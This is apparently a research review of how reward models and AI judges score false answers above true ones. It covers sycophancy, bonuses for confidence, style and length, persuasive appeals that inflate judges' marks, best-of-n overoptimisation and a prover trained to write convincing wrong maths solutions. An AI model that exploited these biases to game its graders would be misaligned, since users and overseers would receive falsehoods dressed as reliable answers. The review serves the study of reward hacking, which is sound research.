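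The effect may depend on the policy as well as the reward model, which would help explain these mixed results. Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are over-represented among the policy's high-scoring answers. The same reward model could therefore reduce sycophancy in a policy whose sycophantic answers are mostly clumsy and increase it in one whose sycophantic answers are well written.

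Sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began, so the reward model can't be its only source. The team also found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions and GPT-4 on 42%. These assistants date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

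### What the human judgements reward

To see where the reward model's preferences might come from, the team analysed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's public preference data, which had been among the training data for the Claude 2 reward model. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more authoritative and which better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice:

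P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ α_i φ_i).

Here φ_i is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α_i measures how much the feature affects the predicted choice. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, close to the roughly 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, no single feature moved an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points from 50%. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 56% chance corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24. Agreement with the user had the largest effect in the main analysis, and truthfulness had the fifth largest. Both made an answer more likely to be preferred. Agreement always stayed among the strongest features when the researchers repeated the analysis on six subsets of the data and with individual features left out,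 although authoritativeness sometimes overtook it.

Suppose the only change to a truthful answer is that it now agrees with the user but is false. In the main analysis, it gains up to 0.24 for agreeing and loses less for being false, so it would win between 50% and 56% of comparisons with the truthful answer. This advantage is small, but optimisation could still exploit it, and it would be larger if the false answer were also more authoritative.

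The estimate for truthfulness is weaker than it looks because it has no independent ground truth. The regression measures the reward for answers that GPT-4, a 2023 language model, rated as more truthful. The errors GPT-4 missed are likely to be among the most convincing ones, so the estimate is probably least reliable for convincing false answers.

### Newer tests

More recent benchmarks cover many more reward models, but most of these benchmarks use false answers that nobody selected for persuasiveness. The factuality part of RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, contains 475 questions from real users, each with one true answer and three false ones. The false answers contain ordinary mistakes in slightly under half of the questions and planted mistakes in the rest. One false answer, about the difference between Test and one-day cricket, includes a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting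 sixes.

The wrong answers in PPE Correctness are all ordinary errors. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), the benchmark has 2,555 prompts with 32 model answers each. The prompts come from exam questions, mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks with checkable answers. Malik and colleagues ran it on 17 of their own reward models.

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 reward models on long answers. Its reasoning part has 458 pairs, each containing a correct and an incorrect mathematical solution. Both kinds of solution average about 6,000 tokens. The incorrect solutions are again ordinary mistakes.

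| Test | False answers | True answer | How often a false answer scores highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, all misconceptions | Written to deceive, best of 4,096 | One-line denial | 95% |
| Sharma and colleagues, hardest misconceptions | Written to deceive, best of 4,096 | Paragraph of explanation | 45% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | Three per question, some ordinary and some planted | One accurate answer | 15–31% |
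| PPE Correctness | Ordinary errors | Correct answer from a model | About 35–43% |
| Long-form RewardBench, reasoning | Ordinary errors | Correct solution from a model | 21–35% |

The RewardBench 2 range covers the 15 leading reward models in the paper's main table that are not language models acting as judges. The PPE range leaves out three reward models that the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences. It is correct only if the published scores are pairwise accuracies, as they appear to be. The last row covers reward models that output a score directly.

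We need to convert the RewardBench 2 figures before comparing them with figures for pairs. When a reward model fails on a question, it has scored at least one of the three false answers, and possibly all three, above the true one. A failure rate of 15% therefore means that the model scores the false answer higher in 5% to 15% of pairs, and a failure rate of 31% means 10% to 31%.

After this conversion, ordinary errors on PPE Correctness are scored above true answers more often than the partly deliberate errors on RewardBench 2. The choice of reward models does not seem to fully explain the difference. One of Malik and colleagues' best 8-billion-parameter reward models failed on about 26% of the RewardBench 2 factuality questions, so it scored the false answer higher in at most about 26% of those pairs. On PPE Correctness, the same model did so in about 35% of pairs. This is probably because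 PPE includes graduate-level science and other hard problems, where spotting the mistake requires solving the problem.

A direct comparison within RewardBench 2 supports the same conclusion. Reward models did worse when Malik and colleagues built the factuality questions using only ordinary errors than when they used only planted ones. A model that makes a mistake while trying to be right may produce an error that fits the rest of its answer, whereas an error planted on request can be easier to spot, so telling a model to deceive does not guarantee a convincing falsehood. The false answers used by Sharma and colleagues had the further advantage of being selected from thousands of attempts, a step that none of the three newer benchmarks in the table used.

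In another Long-form RewardBench test, Huang and colleagues inserted a single factual or safety error at different places in answers of different lengths. The error's position significantly affected accuracy. Longer answers made errors harder to detect for language models acting as judges, but had little effect on reward models that output a score directly. On the reasoning pairs, however, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the incorrect solution only about 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues attribute the judges' advantage on those pairs to being able to reason in writing before they decide.

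*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) trains a policy to write solutions that have wrong final answers but score highly for reasoning quality, for use as negative training examples. Ordinary sampling can also produce errors with very high scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a long, wrong mathematical answer whose score was at the 99.8th percentile of all the answers scored.

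### Training data and selection in RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on two collections of preference data. The Tulu 3 project's collection has 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and Skywork's has 80,000 comparisons chosen from existing data sets. Across five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the best reward models trained on the Tulu data scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on factuality than those trained on the Skywork data. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a false answer came first on about 25% of the questions after training on the Tulu data and 37% after training on the Skywork data. But the Skywork data gave the better average score across the whole benchmark for all five starting models, so someone choosing by that average would have picked the reward model that put a false answer first more often.

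Increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters also raised factuality scores, by about 7 points in each of the two model families tested when both collections were combined.

Malik and colleagues' best-of-16 tests on 113 reward models used only ordinary errors. The researchers generated the answers with Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fairly weak model, because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. Of the benchmark's parts, factuality had the highest correlation with the test results. Results on PopQA, a set of factual questions, correlated less with the benchmark than results on most of the other tasks did.

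These tests support using factuality scores to predict how well a reward model will select answers from a weak policy. But they measure average performance on each task, so they do not show how often a false answer scored above a true one in the same set of 16 answers. They also do not show what would happen with a stronger policy, which makes fewer mistakes, though those mistakes may be more convincing.

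### Wrong labels among the convincing errors

Some of the false answers that score above true ones in these benchmarks may not be false. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels by comparing the choices of 114 models on about 21,000 benchmark items. Stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones, so Land and Bikel flagged the items where agreement with the label tended to fall as models got stronger. Across all the benchmarks, a language model that reviewed the items rated 81% of the flagged ones mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

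About 10% of the factuality items analysed from RewardBench 2 (37 of 380) were flagged as having doubtful labels. Most reward models agree with flagged labels about 38% of the time. If that rate also holds for the factuality items, the flagged items account for about 6 percentage points of a typical reward model's failure rate. For a model with a measured failure rate of 25%, that would be almost a quarter of its failures.

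The audit also casts doubt on the lowest failure rate in the RewardBench 2 range above, which belongs to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. That model agreed with 78% of the flagged labels. If it agrees with them as often on the factuality items, this adds about 4 points to its score compared with a typical reward model. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with public benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but it is impossible to tell which from the responses alone.

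Land and Bikel flagged the highest share of items, 32%, in the hard chat section of RM-Bench, another benchmark of reward models. Each item there pairs a short accurate answer with a detailed answer into which the benchmark's creators injected factual errors. Land and Bikel suggest that the penalty for brevity can outweigh the injected error, so a judge asked for the better answer may reasonably choose the longer one. The short answers cause the same difficulty here as the one-line denials did in the misconception study.

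Land and Bikel note that their audit also flags a correctly labelled item when weaker models guess at random and stronger models converge on a plausible wrong answer, because the responses look the same as they would if the label were wrong. This matters especially for measuring the deception premium, since deleting every flagged item unchecked could remove the most convincing false answers. Malik and colleagues' two-model filter carries the same risk.

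## Which features of a false answer earn the extra reward?

The tests described so far score whole answers. They show how often a false answer wins but not which features raise its score, because a false answer from a capable model tends to be fluent, detailed and confident all at once. Other researchers have changed one of these features at a time and measured how the score changed.

Some features may raise the score of any answer, true or false. Others may raise only a false answer's score, for example by hiding its error. The second kind adds its full effect to the deception premium, while the first kind cancels out because it raises both scores. An experiment can tell the two kinds apart by giving the same feature to true and false answers.

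### Stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a confidence score to the end of each answer without changing the answer itself. They used RewardBench, which has a "chosen" answer and a worse "rejected" one for each prompt. Before each prompt, they added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10. They then made two copies of the same answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and one with a random score from 0 to 3.

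The team tested a reward model, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, and a policy, Tulu 2 DPO 7B, whose probabilities can serve as a reward. Both consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, for chosen and rejected answers alike. When the team put low confidence on the chosen answer and high confidence on the rejected one, both models picked the rejected answer much more often than before. Other reward models showed the same preference to varying degrees, and the effect was weaker without the instruction to state confidence. Because RewardBench's rejected answers are not all false, the test shows that confidence earns extra reward regardless of an answer's overall quality, but it doesn't isolate the role of truth.

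The paper's training results give a better idea of how much a policy can exploit this bonus. The team trained Llama 3 8B with PPO against an ordinary reward model, adding a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. They then measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On grade-school maths problems answered without working, the trained policy was right 10.5% of the time and had a calibration error of 89.5 points. The two figures add up to 100, as they would if the policy claimed full confidence every time.

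That policy had little room to get worse, because the same calculation gives about 98% before reinforcement learning, but the change is clearer on other questions. Assuming the policy was overconfident at every level of stated confidence, its average confidence rose from about 87% to 99% on TruthfulQA and from about 93% to nearly 100% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. A Mistral 7B policy changed by at most 3 points. It was trained with a different reward model, a lower learning rate and a penalty for drifting that started five times as strong, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

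To correct this, Leng and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model to score chosen answers higher when they expressed high confidence and rejected answers higher when they expressed low confidence. Training Llama against the fine-tuned reward model instead of the original lowered its calibration error from 22 points to 12 on CommonsenseQA and from 55 to 40 on TruthfulQA, without any large loss of accuracy.

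### Direct and hedged answers

People more often say they are unsure than rate their confidence out of ten. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how reward models score such hedged answers, using four sets of questions with known answers. Each answer came in a direct version ("The answer is …") and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model that can distinguish true answers from false ones on the subject should rank the direct true answer first, followed by the hedged true answer, the hedged false answer and the direct false answer.

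The table shows how often the true answer beats a direct false one, averaged over the four sets of questions. The first column comes from adding the published penalty for hedging to the second column.

| Reward model | True answer direct | True answer hedged | True answer hedged, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 50% | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 60% |
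| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 72% |

Hedging lowered the true answer's win rate by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Across the five reward models, a direct false answer outscored a hedged true one about 56% of the time. The worst results were on grade-school maths, where Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged true answer higher in only 26.5% of comparisons.

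The correction in the last column removes one direction from the reward model's final activations and leaves the rest unchanged. The team took the average activations over hedged answers minus the average over direct ones as the direction that represents hedging. They then replaced the activations *h* on each new answer with *h* − (*p*·*h*)*p* before computing the score, where *p* is that direction scaled to length one. The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to roughly zero, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

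Hedged true answers win about as often after the correction as direct true answers did before. False answers still win about a third of the time, because the correction removes the penalty on hedging but adds no factual information to the reward model.

The same data do not suggest that reward models give directness a larger bonus when the answer is false. For false answers, the four newer reward models preferred the direct version in 72% to 99% of cases, apart from AllenAI-Llama-8B on one set of questions, where the figure was 37%. For true answers that the reward model already ranked correctly, they preferred the direct version in 85% to 100% of cases. The rate for true answers was higher for all five reward models on all four sets. Part of the difference comes from selection, since the rate for true answers covers only questions on which the reward model was right, and it is hard to infer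 the size of the bonus from rates so close to 100%. The reward models favour directness in general, and slightly more often when they already favour the answer.

The team appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to true answers and checked whether the label each reward model preferred correlated with its ability to pick out the true answer. The correlation ranged from about zero for DeBERTa to 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. In some reward models, the preference for confidence therefore partly reflects how well the model can pick out the true answer, and correcting the bias can remove that information too.

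These answers were short, and the only hedging phrase was "I'm not entirely sure", which a rater might reasonably find unhelpful on an easy maths problem.

### Style and length

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test whether reward models favour polish over correctness. GPT-4o wrote both the true and the false answers. In the chat section, the team used a jailbreak prompt to make it insert factual errors, and people checked the results. In maths and programming, the false answers were GPT-4o's own failed attempts, identified using known solutions and unit tests. GPT-4o wrote each answer in three styles: a short summary, a detailed answer in plain text, and a detailed answer with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points.

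Each question has a true answer and a false answer, each written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons. The benchmark's hard condition contains the three comparisons in which the false answer has the more elaborate style. The table shows how often four of the nearly 40 reward models preferred the true answer.

| Reward model | True answer more elaborate | Same style | False answer more elaborate |
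|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89% | 75% | 47% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81% | 71% | 56% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 91% | 70% | 35% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 58% | 68% | 69% |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall average, but it did slightly worse than chance in the hard condition. It chose the true answer only 28.4% of the time in maths and 30.7% in programming. An elaborate style does not always help an answer, since SOLAR tended to prefer the plainer one.

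A rough calculation can compare the effects of style and correctness. It assumes that correctness and a more elaborate style each add a fixed amount to an answer's lead, and that the remaining variation is normally distributed. Under these assumptions, Skywork's 89% and 47% imply that the more elaborate style added about 15% more to the lead than correctness did. They also imply that the true answer should win 72% of comparisons when the styles match, close to the actual 75%. A style bonus of the same size for true and false answers therefore fits the results fairly well. However, the calculation mixes four subjects, including safety, where the "correct" answer may be a refusal rather than a true statement.

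Since a true answer can have headings too, the hard condition alone is weak evidence about the deception premium. The same-style comparison comes closer to measuring it, and there the false answer scored higher about 25% of the time. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, scored by another reward model. A correct sentence naming quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the false version to 4.66. The correct sentence might well have gained as much from the same clause, but the example does not include that version.

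Scoring correctness separately does not solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward gives separate scores for correctness and verbosity, but its correctness scores for true and false answers overlapped heavily in maths and programming. They separated clearly only in the safety section.

Developers have since tried to train the preference for length out of their reward models, and some have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues compared false answers to maths problems, averaging 184 words, with true answers in two lengths, 171 and 477 words. The older DeBERTa model scored the true answer higher 50% of the time when it was short and 84% when it was long. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the rate fell from 81% with the short version to 56% with the long one, and for the three Skywork models it fell by 8 to 14 points. With these four models, a concise false answer therefore does better against a long true answer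 than against a short one. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions, so clumsy padding or new errors may explain part of the drop.

Removing a length direction from the activations, as was done for hedging, returned AllenAI-Llama-8B to 76% on long true answers. DeBERTa fell from 84% to 47%, which suggests that its apparent skill came almost entirely from length. On RewardBench 2, all five reward models still tended to give longer answers higher scores. That raw correlation does not isolate the effect of length, whereas Reber and colleagues' double rewriting aims to.

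### Persuasive wording

A false answer can also include text urging the grader to accept it. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, using 14 language models as judges rather than reward models. GPT-4o wrote mathematical solutions with deliberate errors, and the judges scored them from 0 to 5. The team then added a sentence or so of persuasion without changing the mathematics.

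Researchers tested seven kinds of appeal. For instance, an appeal to authority claimed that a mathematics expert had validated the solution, and an appeal to consistency claimed that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. The largest rise in marks was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19, when GPT-3.5 Turbo marked solutions to competition problems and the solutions contained an appeal to consistency. GPT-4o was least affected, but its marks still rose by up to 4.2%. Larger models were not much less susceptible, combining appeals strengthened the effect, and warnings in the judge's instructions only partly reduced it.

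Typical effects were smaller. The team reports detailed results for four judges on six sets of problems, or 24 cases for each appeal. Appeals to consistency raised the mark in 22 cases, by 3.55% on average, and appeals to authority raised it in 18, by 2.49%. These averages exclude the cases in which the appeal failed. Appeals to pity raised the mark in only 7 cases and lowered the marks given by Qwen 2.5 72B on all six sets.

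The scores that faulty solutions received before any persuasion are arguably more worrying than the few tenths of a point that persuasion added. On average, Qwen 2.5 14B gave these solutions between 3.0 and 3.7 out of 5, and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them between 3.9 and 4.4. Some of these high scores may be fair credit for correct steps.

All the solutions in the main test were wrong, so its results don't show whether correct ones would have gained as much. But some of the appeals involve false statements, such as claiming an expert's approval that the answer never received or citing past judgements that the judge never made. Even if the judge raises the score of any answer equally for such claims, an answer can gain from them only by including a falsehood. A true answer can often use the same formatting and directness without becoming false.

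### What human raters miss

Some of these preferences may start with the human raters. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd-workers checked 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten types of error, while other workers rated the overall quality of the same texts. A refusal to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

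The researchers then told language models to write either authoritatively and persuasively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and collected judgements on 1,500 texts. To estimate the true error rates, they checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. The crowd-workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts with the default tone, although the researchers had found fewer. The researchers suggest that the cautious texts contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

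The effect of tone depends on whether the answer is true, so it is more than a simple bonus for style. An assertive tone helps a false answer by making its errors harder to notice, a benefit that an answer without errors doesn't get. A cautious tone can harm a true answer by making raters suspect errors that aren't there, and a confident true answer avoids this suspicion.

Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. The researchers point out that it is hard to say which causes which, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. They knew the hypothesis when they checked the texts, and the language models date from 2023. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at the same rated quality. This fits the idea that training on human judgements increases assertiveness, but the models differed in many other ways.

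There is little later evidence from people. One small example is *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), which reports how students rated a language model's feedback on their physics solutions. Two expert raters found errors in 13 of 64 pieces of feedback. The 27 students in the comparison who received correct feedback rated its correctness at 4.3 on average, and the 9 who received incorrect feedback rated it at 4.0. With so few students, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 1.0, so the test does not show that students were unable to tell correct feedback from incorrect. The study also did not vary the wording, so it is unclear how much a confident tone contributed to the ratings.

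### When a general bonus still pays for falsehood

Most of the measured bonuses for confidence and style also go to true answers, which limits the deception premium on questions with a clear, known answer. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for being true and 1 for sounding certain. If both answers sound certain, the true one gets 1.5 and the false one gets 1, so the premium is −0.5.

The result changes when the truth is uncertain. Nobody knows for sure what killed Alexander the Great. An accurate answer might name malaria and typhoid as possibilities and explain why the evidence doesn't settle the matter, and it would score 0.5. An answer stating that historians have proved it was malaria is false but sounds certain, so it scores 1. The premium is now +0.5, even though the reward model gives the same bonuses as before, because the true answer can't get the bonus for certainty without becoming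 false.

Rewarding detail causes a similar problem when the truth is dull. If someone asks why a company's shares fell by 1% yesterday, the best answer may be that prices often move that much for no identifiable reason. A false answer can give a cause, a chain of events and a lesson for investors. The true answer can add background on how markets work, but it can't offer an equally specific story. If the reward model rewards specific detail enough, it will score the false answer higher.

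The experiments on hedging and style used questions with settled answers, so they do not directly measure the extra reward for false answers on questions where an honest answer has to express doubt. On a settled question, the best true answer can be direct, and it beat the direct false answer about 66% of the time on average. Hedged true answers won 44% of the time, which is probably the better guide for questions that call for doubt.

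A general bonus for confidence also encourages guessing when the truth is known but the policy doesn't know it. Let *q* be the chance that the policy's best guess is right. With the rewards above, a confident guess earns 0.5*q* + 1 on average and a hedged guess earns 0.5*q*. Confidence adds 1 whatever *q* is, so the policy has no reason to show doubt even when it is almost certainly wrong. If confidence instead added 1 for a right guess and subtracted 1 for a wrong one, its expected value would be 2*q* − 1, which is positive only when *q* is above 50%.

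Leng and colleagues tried a rule of this shape as their second remedy. It takes the score of the answer without its confidence statement, *r*, and the running average of such scores, *m*. With *s* for stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the new reward is

*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

Full confidence therefore adds 1 to the reward of an answer that scores 1 above average and subtracts 1 from the reward of an answer that scores 1 below. On TruthfulQA, the Llama policy trained this way had a calibration error of 35 points, compared with 55 for the policy trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward. But the rule uses the learned score as its measure of correctness, so it penalizes confidence in a clumsy false answer only because that answer scores low. A convincing false answer that scores above average earns even more by sounding confident than it did before.

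## What does a deliberate search for high-scoring false answers find?

Experiments on confidence and style change one feature that a researcher picked in advance. Selection and training act on every feature that raises the score, so a search can also find weaknesses that nobody thought to test. Most searches use math problems, whose final answers are easy to check.

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

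When a policy's *n* attempts at a maths problem include both right and wrong solutions, best-of-n selects a wrong one exactly when a wrong solution outscores every right one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) works out what this condition implies as *n* grows.

With one draw, the reward model has no influence and accuracy is *p*. With two draws, it matters only if one solution is right and the other is wrong. If a random right solution outscores a random wrong one with probability *w*, accuracy is

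*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*.

This exceeds *p* whenever *w* is above 50%, so even a mediocre reward model helps at first.

With many draws, there are about *np* right solutions and *n*(1 − *p*) wrong ones, and only the best of each group matters. If scores are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of *n* draws scores roughly μ + σ√(2 log *n*). The second term keeps growing while the first stays fixed. The group with the wider spread therefore wins in the end, even if its mean is lower. Setting the two maxima equal gives a rough estimate of where the wrong solutions catch up:

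*n*\* = exp[(μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²)].

The invented reward models A and B show how much the spread of scores can matter. Both prefer the true answer in 74% of comparisons, but A spreads the scores of false answers three times as widely as those of true ones, while B spreads both equally. The table gives best-of-n accuracy for a policy that is right half the time.

| Draws | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
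|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 61% | 71% |
| 16 | 35% | 84% |
| 64 | 7% | 90% |

Accuracy with A peaks at about 63%, at three draws. The formula gives a crossover of 1.6, so it is only a rough guide when *n* is small.

If a perfect checker selected the solution, the search would fail only when all *n* solutions were wrong. The probability of that is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed scores, a learned reward model removes errors much more slowly, even when it eventually selects the right solutions.

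### The first overoptimisation curves

Researchers saw the rise and fall years before they had this theory. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school maths problems, and trained verifiers to judge whether a solution was correct. They generated many solutions to each problem and selected the one the verifier ranked highest. This improved accuracy substantially, but *V-STaR* (2024) notes that performance decayed when the number of candidates became large. In *V-STaR*'s own experiments on GSM8K, one common type of verifier stopped choosing effectively among candidates once there were more than four. These verifiers had learned from correctness labels, so best-of-n can fail even without biased human raters.

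*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the same pattern with a "proxy" reward model that had learned from the preferences of a "gold" one. As optimisation against the proxy got stronger, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score followed the curve

*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). More draws increase *d* only slowly, from about 1.4 at 16 draws to 2.4 at 1,024. The coefficients α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made the gold score predictable. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as large as for smaller policies.

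A newer study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), uses a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It varies the number of training comparisons, *M*, from 600 to 300,000 and finds that a curve in √(log *M*) fits the results well. That term grows by only 40% over this 500-fold range, which suggests that adding more comparisons of the same kind brings slow progress.

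Both studies use a learned score as the ground truth, so a drop in that score may reflect rambling or bad formatting as easily as falsehood.

### Current reward models on problems with known answers

Yano and colleagues used a public collection with 10,000 solutions for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and policy. The problems cover school and competition maths, formal proofs and programming. The researchers scored the solutions with six open reward models and published the means and variances for three combinations of policy and maths data set. In all 18 cases, right answers had the higher mean score. In 16 of them, wrong answers also had the larger variance in score, as under reward model A.

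The size of the difference in spread matters as much as its direction. On GSM8K, with solutions by Llama 3 8B, the crossover comes at about 20 draws for a reward model called RAMO, based on its published figures. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives a 17-digit number of draws, so the wrong answers would never catch up in practice. These estimates are crude, because the published figures summarise a whole data set, while each answer competes only with other answers to the same problem.

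The formula can also overstate the danger. Variance counts low scores as well as high ones, and on GSM8K the scores of wrong answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail for all six reward models. So part of the extra spread comes from very bad answers with very low scores, which don't help any wrong answer win.

The table shows how accuracy changed when the team increased the number of draws from 32 to 8,192. The last two columns cover the problems the team classed as cases of reward hacking.

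| Reward model | All problems, 32 draws | All problems, 8,192 draws | Hacking cases, 32 draws | Hacking cases, 8,192 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Problems picked out for reward hacking will show a fall, so the averages over all problems are a better guide to the overall effect. Those averages rose with every reward model in the table. Yet in 71% of the individual cases, right answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers had the wider spread, which is the theory's condition for an eventual fall. Either the fall comes after 8,192 draws on many of those problems, or gains on other problems outweigh it.

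The lowest figures partly reflect the design. If the team drew without repeats, a sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 contains the pool's top-scoring answer 82% of the time, so accuracy depends largely on whether that answer is right.

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, looked at how reliably best-of-n picks the right answer to a given question. On one university-level maths question, the policy was right 30% of the time. Selecting answers with the reward model ArmoRM raised this rate, but it stayed below 80% however many answers the researchers drew. On about 175 of 500 such questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of picking the right answer, so the outcome depended heavily on which answers were drawn.

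The same paper compares best-of-n with majority voting, which ignores the reward model and picks the most common final answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, majority voting did better than best-of-128 in five of six combinations of policy and reward model. The gap was largest with ArmoRM and Llama 3.1 8B, where majority voting got 61% right and best-of-128 got 52%.

Rakhsha and colleagues combine the two methods. They draw many small random subsets of the answers, let the reward model pick a winner from each, and return the most common final answer among the winners. This got 63% right with ArmoRM and Llama 3.1 8B, and improved on best-of-n in 25 of 30 test settings. So the scores contain useful information, but a single extreme score is unreliable. A wrong solution that scores very well by luck can win best-of-n alone, but to win the vote, its final answer has to come up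 repeatedly among the winners. Voting should therefore remove isolated errors, but it offers little protection against a misconception that the policy repeats often.

### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* tries to stop the fall by correcting the scores. The method trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers, then subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each score. This penalizes unusual answers, on which the network predicts poorly. The researchers trained the network only on GSM8K and tested it on GSM8K, MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. Llama 3.2 3B wrote the answers, and an open reward model called OASST scored them.

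| Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, best *n* | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model, *n* = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Corrected score, *n* = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Most typical answer, *n* = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the reward model's score worked best. Accuracy fell to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, but the grader probably marked many of the selected answers wrong because they lacked the required format. Many of those tasks are multiple choice, where random guessing would do far better, so the drop is weak evidence that false answers scored highest.

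The paper's example shows the same difficulty. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question asks for the difference between Raymond's laundry and David's, which is 100 pounds. The solution that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 took half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's and got 50, an error that a hurried reader could easily miss. The correction moved the solution down to 996th place, but the solution also ignored the required answer format, which the researchers think is probably why the method flagged it as unusual. If the solution had made the same error in the right format, the correction might have left it near the top.

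### A model trained to write wrong solutions

Best-of-n can only choose among answers that a policy already gives, but reinforcement learning can train the policy to give wrong answers it would almost never have written before. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning this way in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), with grade-school maths problems and models from the GPT-4 family.

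A small model, the verifier, scored solutions. It was in effect a reward model trained directly on correctness, using the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of right and wrong solutions. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions and earned reward for those that the verifier scored highly, provided they were right when it played the "helpful" role or wrong when it played the "sneaky" role. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, then trained the prover again from its starting point.

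In the first few rounds, the sneaky role learned to write wrong solutions that scored, on average, at least as high as the right solutions from the helpful role. This comparison is fairer than most because the prover trained for high scores in both roles. Even a reward model trained on the truth could therefore stop favouring right solutions when a stronger model optimised against it. The team usually stopped a round once the scores were level, so the results don't show how much higher the wrong solutions could have scored.

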